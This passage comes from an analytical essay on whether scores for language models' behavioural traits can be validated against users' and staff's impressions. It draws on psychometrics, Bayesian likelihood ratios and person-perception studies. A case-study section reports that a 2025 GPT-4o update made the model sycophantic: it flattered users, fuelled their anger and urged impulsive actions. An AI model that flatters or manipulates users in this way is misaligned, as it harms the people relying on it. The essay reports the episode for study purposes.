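Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject both approaches as too complicated. They call a test valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this definition, validity is a fact about the test rather than a judgement about the evidence, so a test could be valid before anyone had shown that it was. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom and his co-authors as saying that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". A match with impressions would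 be weak support at best, because warmth scores and users' opinions could rise and fall together without warmth causing either.

This is a sensible warning, but Freiesleben doubts that researchers can apply the causal account to language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Defenders of the account could look for the attribute among the model's internal components. Researchers have found components connected with the Golden Gate Bridge and with addition, but Freiesleben finds nothing comparable for broad abilities such as reasoning. Defenders could instead say that the ability is the behaviour. He replies that one behaviour does not generally cause another, so they would be left with correlations much like Cronbach and Meehl's network. They could also stop speaking of measuring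 models' abilities, but he considers this too restrictive because such language helps people describe and predict what models do.

Freiesleben's objection concerns capabilities and seems weaker for behavioural tendencies. A warmth profile need only describe how a model is disposed to write, and developers can change such dispositions through training. If they trained a model to be warmer and its score rose, they would have some causal evidence without finding warmth inside the model. They would still need to show that the training had changed the model's warmth and not just its punctuation.

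### Should researchers apply human tests to models?

A more basic objection is that tests designed for people may measure nothing meaningful in a language model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) compares using such tests to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

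Their argument rests on how psychologists build questionnaires. A simple model of a person's answer to one question is

*answer = a + b × trait + noise*

where *a* is a baseline and *b* is the strength of the connection between the trait and the answer. Psychologists estimate these values from the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A score has the same meaning in another group only if the values are about the same there, a condition known as measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this for language models. A model can always fill in the questionnaire, but its answers may vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the trait.

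Sühr and colleagues also show that a model can easily resemble people by accident. On one common personality questionnaire, average human scores for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the questions are reversed, so agreeing with "I am outgoing" raises the extraversion score and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that strongly agrees with everything scores 5 on one half and 1 on the other, for an average of 3. This profile looks fairly human, although the answers don't depend on what the questions mean. Sühr and colleagues borrow from Meehl the principle that a good test puts a theory in "grave danger" of refutation. Matching the human averages is not such a test, because a model can do so by giving the same answer every time.

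Freiesleben accepts that human theories may not transfer to models, but he would still start with them. People understand a word such as "reasoning" in its ordinary human sense even when it describes a machine, so a different technical definition would mislead them. The disagreement is narrower than the title of Sühr and colleagues' paper suggests, because they allow researchers to recalibrate existing tests for models. Both sides want evidence from models before anyone interprets the scores.

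Writing new questions for language models does not solve the problem by itself. Contreras wrote his questionnaire specifically for them, and its scores still had almost no relation to human ratings of the models' writing.

The objection applies less directly to measures of warmth in real conversations, because readers can judge the tone of a text without assuming that its author has a human personality. But people expect a friend they call "warm" to care what happens to them next week, and neither a warmth score nor a user's impression of a pleasant reply shows that a model cares in this way.

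### How AI evaluations compare

Most AI evaluations fall well short of these standards. In *Measuring what Matters*, 29 specialists reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests of language models, known as benchmarks, at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Feature | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
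| Compared the benchmark with others on similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared models' results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8 per cent) were contested, so only about 41 per cent of the articles gave a widely agreed definition. The researchers mention "harmlessness" as a typical contested term, and warmth would surely be another. The figure of 53.4 per cent is also generous, because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

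These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded each of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so it does not show whether studies like Anthropic's do better or worse.

The researchers make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, check whether the test was in the models' training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify each step from definition to conclusion. Error analysis would be especially useful for a warmth measure. If the judge's mistakes were mostly long replies that it had scored as warm, a researcher would know what to fix, whereas the overall rate of agreement with users might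 not reveal the problem.

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest starting with the claim instead of the test. A researcher first decides whether the claim concerns a construct or something directly measurable, then states the claim exactly and looks for evidence that supports it. Good results on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad may support a claim about textbook algebra, but they give much weaker support to a claim that a model reasons as well as a human expert.

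This approach helps with behavioural profiles because evidence can support a narrow claim without supporting a broader one. "The judge found encouragement in more of model A's replies" is a claim about a count, which a researcher can defend by checking the labels. "Model A is warmer" requires evidence that the labels capture warmth, and agreement with impressions can contribute to that evidence. "Model A will comfort lonely people" is a prediction about users, so it needs evidence from lonely people.

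Freiesleben wants researchers to draw up the nomological network before they write test questions. His example is reasoning, for which he borrows a well-supported theory of human abilities. Researchers would first build tests of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and combine them into a reasoning score. They would then check that the score rises with working memory, as the theory predicts, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. Some studies suggest that language models do very well on reasoning tests but badly on tests of working memory. In such a case, either the tests or the theory could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first because AI benchmarks are still immature.

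Freiesleben points out that researchers can give the same model any number of extra tests, while psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs. This is an advantage, but there are few different models and many are closely related, so correlations across models can remain uncertain however many tests each one takes. Research on warmth also lacks a theory as mature as the one he borrows for reasoning.

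Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses the statistical relationships between many benchmark results to estimate the capabilities behind them. Kearns dismisses impressions formed by asking a model a few questions as neither very scalable nor scientific. Factor analysis, psychologists' standard technique for estimating underlying capabilities, tends to find one dominant factor in language models' results, which Kearns argues mostly reflects the size of the model. Computer scientists usually predict performance from scale instead, but this approach doesn't account for measurement error. Kearns combined the two approaches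 in a single statistical model, which fitted the data better than factor analysis and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling approach.

Behavioural measures could have a similar problem. If newer models tended to write longer replies, and both the judge and users found long replies warmer, the warmth scores would agree with the users' impressions even if the judge were measuring only length. Controlling for length would help reveal this, just as Kearns separates a model's size from its capabilities.

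## How much should a match raise confidence in a measure?

A match between scores and impressions is evidence for a measure only if an invalid measure would have been less likely to produce it. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the match if the measure is valid ÷ probability of the match if it is not*

A ratio of 1 means that the match is equally likely either way and should not change anyone's confidence in the measure. For larger or smaller ratios, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio (Kass and Raftery, 1995, *Bayes Factors*). (Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75 per cent.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* adds that evidence affects the comparison between two hypotheses only through this ratio.

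### One match and three matches

Suppose users say that model A is the warmest of three models, and a researcher thinks a new warmth measure has a 50 per cent chance of being valid. A valid measure would put A first 90 per cent of the time, allowing for noise and users' mistakes. An invalid measure would rank the models at random, so it would put A first a third of the time. If the measure puts A first, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 1/3 = 2.7. The odds that the measure is valid rise from 1:1 to 2.7:1, which is a probability of 73 per cent.

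Counting gives the same answer. Of 300 such measures, 150 would be valid, and 135 of those would put A first. Of the 150 invalid ones, 50 would put A first by luck. So 185 measures would match, and 135 of them, or 73 per cent, would be valid.

Kass and Raftery describe evidence with a ratio between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention". Several matches together can provide much stronger evidence. If the same method also picks the expected model for brevity and for caution, and the three matches are independent, the combined ratio is 2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7, or about 19.7. The probability that the method is valid is then 95 per cent. Kass and Raftery call evidence strong from a ratio of 20, although they adapted their scale from an older one by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which used 10.

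The 95 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumptions, including the starting point of 50 per cent. That starting point should be higher for someone who has already seen good evidence that the labels are accurate, and lower for someone who knows how often new measures fail.

| Confidence beforehand | After one match | After three independent matches |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
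| 80% | 92% | 99% |

The calculation also treats the method as valid for all three traits or for none. This makes sense if the main worry is a fault that would affect every score, such as a labeller that can't follow the conversations. But a method could measure warmth well and brevity badly. If each score's validity is independent of the others, each match raises confidence only in its own score, to 73 per cent, and the chance that all three are valid is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73, or 39 per cent.

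The weakest assumption is probably that the traits are independent. The ratios can be multiplied only if an invalid method that gets warmth right by luck is no more likely to get brevity right as a result. Anthropic's caution and depth scores nearly duplicate each other, so a method that got one right by luck would probably get the other right too. If two of the three matches are really one, the ratio falls to 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3, and the probability falls to 88 per cent.

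### Choosing the impressions afterwards

People have said many things about every well-known model, and a researcher who has already seen the scores may more easily remember the remarks that fit them, even without intending to mislead.

Suppose the researcher had six impressions, each about a different trait, and published three that matched without mentioning the others. A valid method would produce at least three matches 99.9 per cent of the time, and an invalid one 32 per cent of the time. The ratio is therefore about 3.1 rather than 19.7, which raises the probability of validity from 50 to 76 per cent. Three selected matches raise confidence hardly more than one unselected match. With twelve impressions to choose from, an invalid method would produce at least three matches 82 per cent of the time, and the probability of validity would rise only to 55 per cent.

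A reader who learns how all six impressions turned out can judge the method much better. Each mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ (2/3) = 0.15, so it counts against the method more heavily than a match counts in its favour.

| Matches out of six | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 5 | 21.5 | 96% |
| 6 | 387 | 99.7% |

Exactly three matches out of six would be strong evidence against the method, because a valid method would nearly always get five or six. A reader's confidence that the method is valid can therefore be 95, 76 or 6 per cent after the same three matches, depending on what happened to the other impressions.

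*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Those three heads alone favour a bias towards heads by 8 to 1. But if the person reported every head and left out the tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the full record favours a bias towards tails by 16 to 1. *Biased information as anti-information*, an essay on the website gwern.net, likewise argues that data filtered in favour of a belief can rationally make a reader less confident in it. If a company had thousands of comments from users and could cite only one vague match, that might lower a reader's confidence in the measure.

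Readers don't know how Anthropic chose the remarks it cites, so they can't tell how much to discount them. Anthropic probably did not choose only remarks that fit perfectly, since it included the description of Sonnet 4.6 as honest.

Writing down the impressions before seeing the scores would remove the problem, because readers would know how many chances the method had to match. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls "predictivism", but a list made in advance is useful either way.

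### "Not valid" compared with a named rival

This section has so far assumed that an invalid measure picks a model at random, but few real measures fail in this way. A faulty measure usually responds to something other than what it is meant to measure, and the chance of a match depends on what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers can almost never calculate how likely the evidence would be if none of the hypotheses they have thought of were true. "The measure is not valid" is a similar catch-all hypothesis, so a researcher has to name a rival explanation to get a usable likelihood ratio.

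A measure intended to capture depth, or how thoroughly a model deals with a question, may instead be capturing reply length. If users call one model "brief" and another "thorough", a program that only counted words would probably agree with them. Suppose that this program and a valid measure of depth would each match such remarks 90 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is then 1, so no number of these matches can help to choose between them.

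The table follows a researcher who starts by assuming a 50 per cent chance that the measure is valid, a 25 per cent chance that it is in effect a word count, and a 25 per cent chance that its ranking is random. The figures are rounded.

| Explanation | Beforehand | After one match | After three independent matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures depth | 50% | 59% | 66% |
| Counts words | 25% | 30% | 33% |
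| Ranks at random | 25% | 11% | 2% |

The matches nearly rule out a random ranking, but they cannot raise confidence in the measure above 67 per cent, because the word count explains every match just as well.

Complaints from users that one model writes long replies with little in them would better test whether a measure tracks depth or length. A valid measure of depth should give that model a low score, while a word count would give it a high one. Suppose a low score is 90 per cent likely if the measure tracks depth and 10 per cent likely if it tracks length. A single match would then have a likelihood ratio of 9 and raise the odds of depth over length from 2:1 to 18:1, which is more than any number of remarks about brief and thorough models could.

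Anthropic does not mention reply length among the factors it adjusted its scores for, so length could explain part of the match on brevity. It could also explain part of the match on hedging, since warnings and qualifications make replies longer. It is less likely to explain the match on warmth. If the labeller simply found long replies warmer, Sonnet 4.6 should have been the most long-winded of the three models, but it scored furthest toward Brevity. This argument assumes that the Brevity end of the axis at least partly reflects length, which is uncertain.

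### Descriptions that fit almost anything

A match also means little if the description would have fitted any scores. The American psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave a personality test to 39 students in his introductory psychology class, and a week later he gave each student a personality sketch with his or her name on it. All the sketches were identical. They consisted of 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." The students were sitting two seats apart, so they could not compare their copies.

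Forer asked the students to rate how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen students gave it 5, eighteen gave it 4, four gave it 3 and one gave it 2, for an average of 4.26. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. Forer also asked them to rate the test, and only one of the 39 gave it less than 4. The student who rated the sketch 2 accepted only five of its statements but still rated the test 4.

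The test played no part in producing the sketches, so the students' approval could not have been evidence for it. Nearly everyone would have accepted the statement about self-criticism whether or not the test worked, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The experiment shows that a worthless procedure can get very high ratings. It does not show that a valid test would get no higher ratings, because Forer had no comparison group that received sketches based on real results.

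Forer concluded that a description's fit to a person is weak evidence unless the description distinguishes that person from others. He argued that almost everyone has almost every trait to some degree, and that people differ in how strong each trait is. Similarly, most AI assistants are helpful, polite and fairly careful, so a launch post that uses these words could describe nearly any of them. The users' remark that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models is better evidence because it would be false of most models.

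Some of Forer's students also misremembered their ratings. Three weeks after revealing the trick, he asked the 32 students present to write down the ratings they had originally given. Eight remembered giving the sketch a lower rating than they had, and none remembered a higher one. People who have seen a model's scores may similarly misremember their earlier impression of the model, recalling it as closer to the scores than it was.

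Trait words can also be loose because they fit several scores. Transparency contributes strongly to both Rigor and Candor, for example, so a lean towards either could have matched the staff's description of Opus 4.7 as transparent. If an invalid method has a one-third chance of matching on each of two unrelated axes, it has a 56 per cent chance of matching on at least one. A valid method would do so 99 per cent of the time. A match is then only 1.8 times as likely from a valid method as from an invalid one, and it raises confidence from 50 to 64 per cent. With three axes, confidence would rise to only 59 per cent.

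A generous rule for what counts as a match has the same effect. Opus 4.6, which staff called brief, is one of two models on the Brevity side. If being on that side is enough for a match, calling a randomly chosen model brief would have matched two times out of three. Even if a valid method would match 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is only 1.35, and confidence rises from 50 to 57 per cent.

### What three models can show

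Researchers could avoid some of this looseness by asking people to rate each model's warmth and correlating their ratings with the scores. With only three models, however, the correlation would have to be at least .997 to reach the usual 5 per cent significance level, according to the University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r*. Unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong less than one time in twenty.

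The threshold is so high because any two points lie exactly on a straight line, so only the third can depart from it. Suppose users gave Sonnet 4.6 an average of 6 out of 7 for warmth, Opus 4.7 an average of 4 and Opus 4.6 an average of 3. Anthropic's figures put the models in the same order, at 0.17, −0.07 (an estimate) and −0.10 towards Warmth. The correlation would be .97, but if the ratings and scores were unrelated and each followed a bell curve, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about 15 per cent of the time.

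Three models can be ranked in six orders, so a random ranking matches the users' ranking one time in six, or 17 per cent of the time. If a valid measure would match the whole ranking 75 per cent of the time, a complete match has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises confidence in the measure from 50 to 82 per cent. Agreement on the warmest model alone can't raise confidence as much, because it is more likely to happen by chance.

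Anthropic's large sample of conversations does not change these limits, because only three models are available for testing whether the positions follow people's impressions from one model to another. Adding even a few models would help. In the UN food agency FAO's *Appendix 5. Significant values of correlation coefficient*, the threshold for a significant correlation falls to .878 for five models and .632 for ten.

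### The value of a weak test

Even so, a defender of informal comparisons could argue that the test was worth doing because it could have failed. If Anthropic's method had ranked Sonnet 4.6 as the coldest of the three models, the researchers would have had good reason to look for a mistake.

In the example with three models, a match on warmth raises confidence in the measure from 50 to 73 per cent, but a mismatch lowers it to 13 per cent. Ranking the supposedly warmest model last would lower it further, to about 6 per cent, if a valid measure would do this only 2 per cent of the time and a random one a third of the time. This would not prove the measure invalid, since the users might be wrong, but strong evidence from elsewhere would be needed to restore confidence in it.

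Avoiding a gross mismatch should raise confidence much less, because a random ranking would also avoid one two-thirds of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ (2/3), or about 1.5, which raises confidence from 50 to 60 per cent. If the alternative is a measure that would also avoid the mismatch, such as a word count tested on remarks about brevity, confidence might not rise at all.

The check is most useful to the researchers, who know which impressions they looked at and can correct the method if it fails. Readers benefit less unless they have reason to think the researchers would have reported a failure. If the researchers would have left any gross mismatch out of the article, not finding one there has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader who was 50 per cent confident in the measure should stay at 50 per cent.

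## How accurate are people's impressions, and what if they contradict the measure?

A mismatch between scores and impressions counts against a measure only if the impressions are usually right. In the earlier example with three models, a match on which was warmest raised confidence in the measure from 50 to 73 per cent, and a mismatch lowered it to 13 per cent. Those figures are based on the assumption that a valid measure would agree with users 90 per cent of the time. If users instead pick out the warmest model only 60 per cent of the time, while a valid measure always does, a match raises confidence only to 64 per cent and a mismatch lowers it to 38 per cent. If users were guessing, neither a match nor a mismatch would change confidence in the measure.

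Psychologists have studied for decades how well people judge one another, and some of their findings probably carry over to language models.

### Agreement among observers is not accuracy

People can separately form the same impression and still be mistaken. Graphology, the practice of reading personality from handwriting, is an example. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, cite a review in which different graphologists' interpretations of handwriting correlated at .42 on average, and untrained people's at .30. Even on a generous estimate, such inferences correlated at only .12 with the writers' actual personality. The untrained judges seem to have agreed because they shared assumptions, such as that untidy writing is a sign of depression, which it did not predict.

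Several hundred users who independently call a model warm could all be making the same assumption, for instance that a model that uses emoji must be warm.

Impressions of people are quite informative. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples in which observers such as friends, relatives and strangers had rated a total of 44,178 people. It compared these ratings with other observers' ratings, people's ratings of themselves, and behaviour. Observers' ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

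Language models' self-ratings are a poor check on people's impressions, because Contreras found almost no relation between models' questionnaire answers and people's ratings of the models' writing. The remaining check is behaviour, which a behavioural profile is supposed to measure. Researchers therefore need a valid measure to tell whether users judge models accurately, which is a problem if they also want to use those judgements to validate the measure.

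Connelly and Ones also found that seeing a person more often improved accuracy, but that substantial gains required closeness. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, and very little with agreeableness, which is probably the human trait most like warmth. It is unclear what would count as closeness to a language model, though long conversations about personal matters might be the nearest equivalent. Someone who has asked a model a thousand short questions about spreadsheets may know less about its character than one would expect from that much use.

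### What an accurate judgement needs

In 1995 the psychologist David Funder described four steps needed to judge a trait correctly. The person must do something relevant to the trait, and the observer must be in a position to perceive it, must notice it and must interpret it correctly. If each step succeeded 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 41 per cent of the time. Even so, according to *Accurate Personality Judgment*, people usually judge each other accurately enough to get by in a complex social world.

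A user's impression of how cautious Claude is could go wrong at every step. Someone who only wants help with spreadsheets gives the model little reason to warn them. If Claude leaves something risky out of its answer without saying so, the user can't tell. A user who skims the reply may miss a warning in the last paragraph, and one who reads the warning may mistake a fair statement of what the model did not know for evasiveness. This last error is the most likely to produce a false consensus, because a whole population can misread the same sentence in the same way.

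Some traits are easier to judge than others. Funder expected observers to be most accurate about traits that show in outward behaviour, such as extraversion, and less accurate about traits that people strongly approve or disapprove of. People display signs of traits that others admire and hide signs of those that others dislike, so these signs are less trustworthy.

In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions*, people's ratings of strangers captured what was distinctive about a person with a coefficient of .16 for easily observed traits and .08 for traits that were hard to observe. The ratings followed the average person's profile much more closely, with coefficients of .43 and .85 respectively. Where people could see little, they seem to have assumed that the stranger was much like everyone else.

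Users can easily see how long a model's replies are, but they usually can't tell what it left out. Their impressions of its candour may therefore mostly repeat what they believe about AI assistants in general. Warmth is also easy to see, but users like it, and developers train models to give replies that people like. So a warm tone may be poor evidence of how a model would treat someone in distress.

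*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) compared people's judgements of themselves with other people's judgements of them. The 165 participants rated their own traits, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each participant. For a standard that did not depend on anyone's opinion, Vazire gave the participants an intelligence test, observed who took charge of a leaderless group discussion, and had them speak for two minutes about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, in a cramped room in front of stern experimenters. *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010) reports that people judged their own anxiety best, while their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. Strangers judged extraversion as well as anyone.

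In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire adds that people close to the participants often rated them more favourably than they rated themselves. Their ratings were still useful because they put the more intelligent people above the less intelligent ones, whereas the self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Similarly, an AI company's employees may think too highly of all their models but still rank them correctly, and a behavioural profile is only meant to rank them.

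In later research, who judged a person most accurately varied with the ability being judged. *Believing in one's abilities* reports that other people often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, while people mostly knew more about their own social abilities than others did. Both were at least somewhat accurate about creativity. In some cases nobody judged accurately.

### Links that observers expect to find

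Training does not always protect observers from error. In a 1967 study described in *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015), Chapman and Chapman asked clinical psychologists what a patient's drawings of people reveal about the patient. Ninety-one per cent said that unusual eyes tend to indicate suspiciousness, and 82 per cent said that a large or emphasised head indicates intelligence. Many earlier studies had found evidence against these links.

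Chapman and Chapman then showed students drawings, each with two randomly assigned statements about the person who had supposedly made it. There was no pattern to find, but the students reported the same links as the clinicians. In 1969 they repeated the exercise with inkblot tests and got a similar result. Other researchers later found that graduate students who had taken a course on a personality questionnaire saw false links for nine out of ten statements, compared with six out of ten for undergraduates.

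King and Koehler showed that such beliefs can be hard to correct with data. They gave people 40 handwriting samples, each with an invented personality profile. Graphologists claim that large handwriting goes with egotism, but for some participants King and Koehler matched large handwriting with modesty, with a correlation of .98. Across the traits they tested, people's judgements still leaned towards the graphologists' claims after the researchers accounted for the real correlations. The researchers traced this bias to associations between words for handwriting and words for personality.

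A model's name could have a similar effect. A haiku is a very short poem, so a user may expect Claude Haiku to be brief and notice its short replies more than its long ones.

Assumptions about which traits go together also distort ratings. Berman and Kenny (1976), in *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, found this effect in both immediate and delayed ratings, and it was about equally strong whatever the real correlation between the traits. A user who assumes that friendly assistants are careless may report that a warm model lacks rigour without checking its facts. The report would fit Anthropic's Warmth vs. Rigor axis whether or not it was accurate.

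Watts and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the cases that people remember. Suppose a user has had 80 conversations with model A and 20 with model B, and each model hedges in a fifth of its conversations.

| | Hedged | Did not hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 | 64 |
| Model B | 4 | 16 |

Suppose two models hedge equally often, but a user has talked to model A four times as much, and so remembers it hedging sixteen times and model B only four. People tend to rely on the cases in which a model hedged and give less weight to those in which it didn't, so this user may conclude that model A hedges more. A widely used model could become known for almost any common habit in this way.

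### Could users notice such small differences?

The largest gap between two models in Anthropic's figures is 0.38 standard deviations, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the Deference vs. Caution axis. A user who has *n* conversations with each model and compares the averages has this chance of putting the two in the right order:

*chance of the right order = Φ(gap × √(n ÷ 2))*

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre. With one conversation each, x is 0.38 × √0.5, or about 0.27, and about 61 per cent of the curve lies below that point.

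| Difference | Gap | Right order after one conversation with each | Conversations with each for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 more cautious than Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 61% | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 warmer than Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 58% | 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 nearer to Brevity than Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 52% | about 390 |

These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, that conversations are independent and that the user perceives each conversation exactly as the measure scores it. If the user's perception correlated only .5 with the score, they would need four times as many conversations to notice the difference in caution, or about 40 with each model.

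The last row affects the one clear mismatch in Anthropic's comparison. Staff called Opus 4.6 brief, while the scores put Sonnet 4.6 slightly nearer to the Brevity end. Hardly anyone could detect the 0.06 gap between their scores in ordinary use, so the mismatch is weak evidence against either the staff's impression or the measure. If the two models' replies differ noticeably in raw length, the staff were probably responding to that.

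People also do badly at detecting relationships much stronger than those Anthropic found between its models and their behaviour. Bowling Green State University's *Annotated Bibliography* (2003) summarises a 1992 experiment in which 48 undergraduates compared pairs of small data sets, one with no correlation and the other with a correlation of .5 or -.5. When they had to choose the more strongly correlated set, they were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did best, at 73 per cent, when they had expected no relationship. Anthropic's largest gap is equivalent to a correlation of only about .19 between the model used and the caution shown. The gap in warmth between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 is equivalent to about .13, and King and Koehler consider a correlation of .12 too small for a person to perceive.

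The users have a stronger case than this suggests, because a small shift in an average makes a bigger difference at the extremes. On the same assumptions, 3.9 per cent of Opus 4.7's conversations would be more than two standard deviations to the cautious side of the mean, compared with 1.6 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's. People would be most likely to remember and complain about these extreme conversations.

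A crowd can also be much more accurate than its members. If 101 people each had one conversation with each model and voted on which was more cautious, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time, provided their errors were independent. An assumption they all shared would push their errors in the same direction, and adding more voters would not correct this.

### Cases in which people noticed first

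In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between trusting favourable measurements and heeding its testers' vague unease about an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, one of which rewarded the model during training for the kinds of replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI later came to believe that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

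Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared data rather than on live users, and the results for behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The staff did not explicitly name sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process included no test for it.

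OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

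The company called the launch the wrong decision. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

Impressions of the model pointed both ways, so they do not show that impressions are more reliable than measurements. Users in the A/B test had favourable impressions, which may have accurately reflected their enjoyment, because people often enjoy being agreed with. The test measured whether users liked the model, but OpenAI treated the result as a sign that the model was good for them. A favourable response was also less informative than usual because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval.

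The testers were right that something was wrong, but "slightly off" could describe almost any fault. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Their unease about this one was a strong warning if they had never had such doubts before, but uninformative if they had them every time.

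In August 2025, users also noticed a problem before tests detected it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Some users reported worse answers early that month, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A routine change on 29 August made the first fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic began investigating in late August, after complaints became more frequent and persistent, and corrected the faults in September.

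Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Rare faults also have little effect on averages. If 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong server, and this made them 50 percentage points more likely to fail, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.4 points. Once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up messages too, so some people had a run of bad replies while others saw nothing unusual. Their reports contradicted each other, but both groups were probably describing their own experience correctly.

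In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff did not at first notice a similar problem. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' own use of the tool initially reproduced the problems. The company later said that more of its staff would use the exact public version instead of the version for testing new features.

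One of the three changes was an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In this case, better measurement supported users' impressions. The instruction was in force for only four days, but anyone who judged a model's brevity from Claude Code during that time was partly judging the instruction's effect.

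The same article describes Opus 4.7 as quite verbose compared with its predecessor. This fits the model's later score of 0.23 towards Depth, for which Anthropic's study cited no impression. The company wrote the remark before collecting the study's conversations, so it can't have adjusted the description to fit the scores. But the remark fits a measure of reply length equally well, and anyone who looks for a match after seeing the scores has a good chance of finding one.

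In other cases people's impressions have been badly wrong. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent, but tasks with AI took them 19 per cent longer. METR's later data suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI.

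The trial concerned productivity rather than character, and the developers had a harder judgement to make than a user who calls a reply warm. The user can look at the reply, but the developers had to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, which they never saw. A remark such as "this model hedges more than others" raises a similar problem, because it depends on how the other models would have answered the same request, which the user usually hasn't seen.

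### Models that recognise their users

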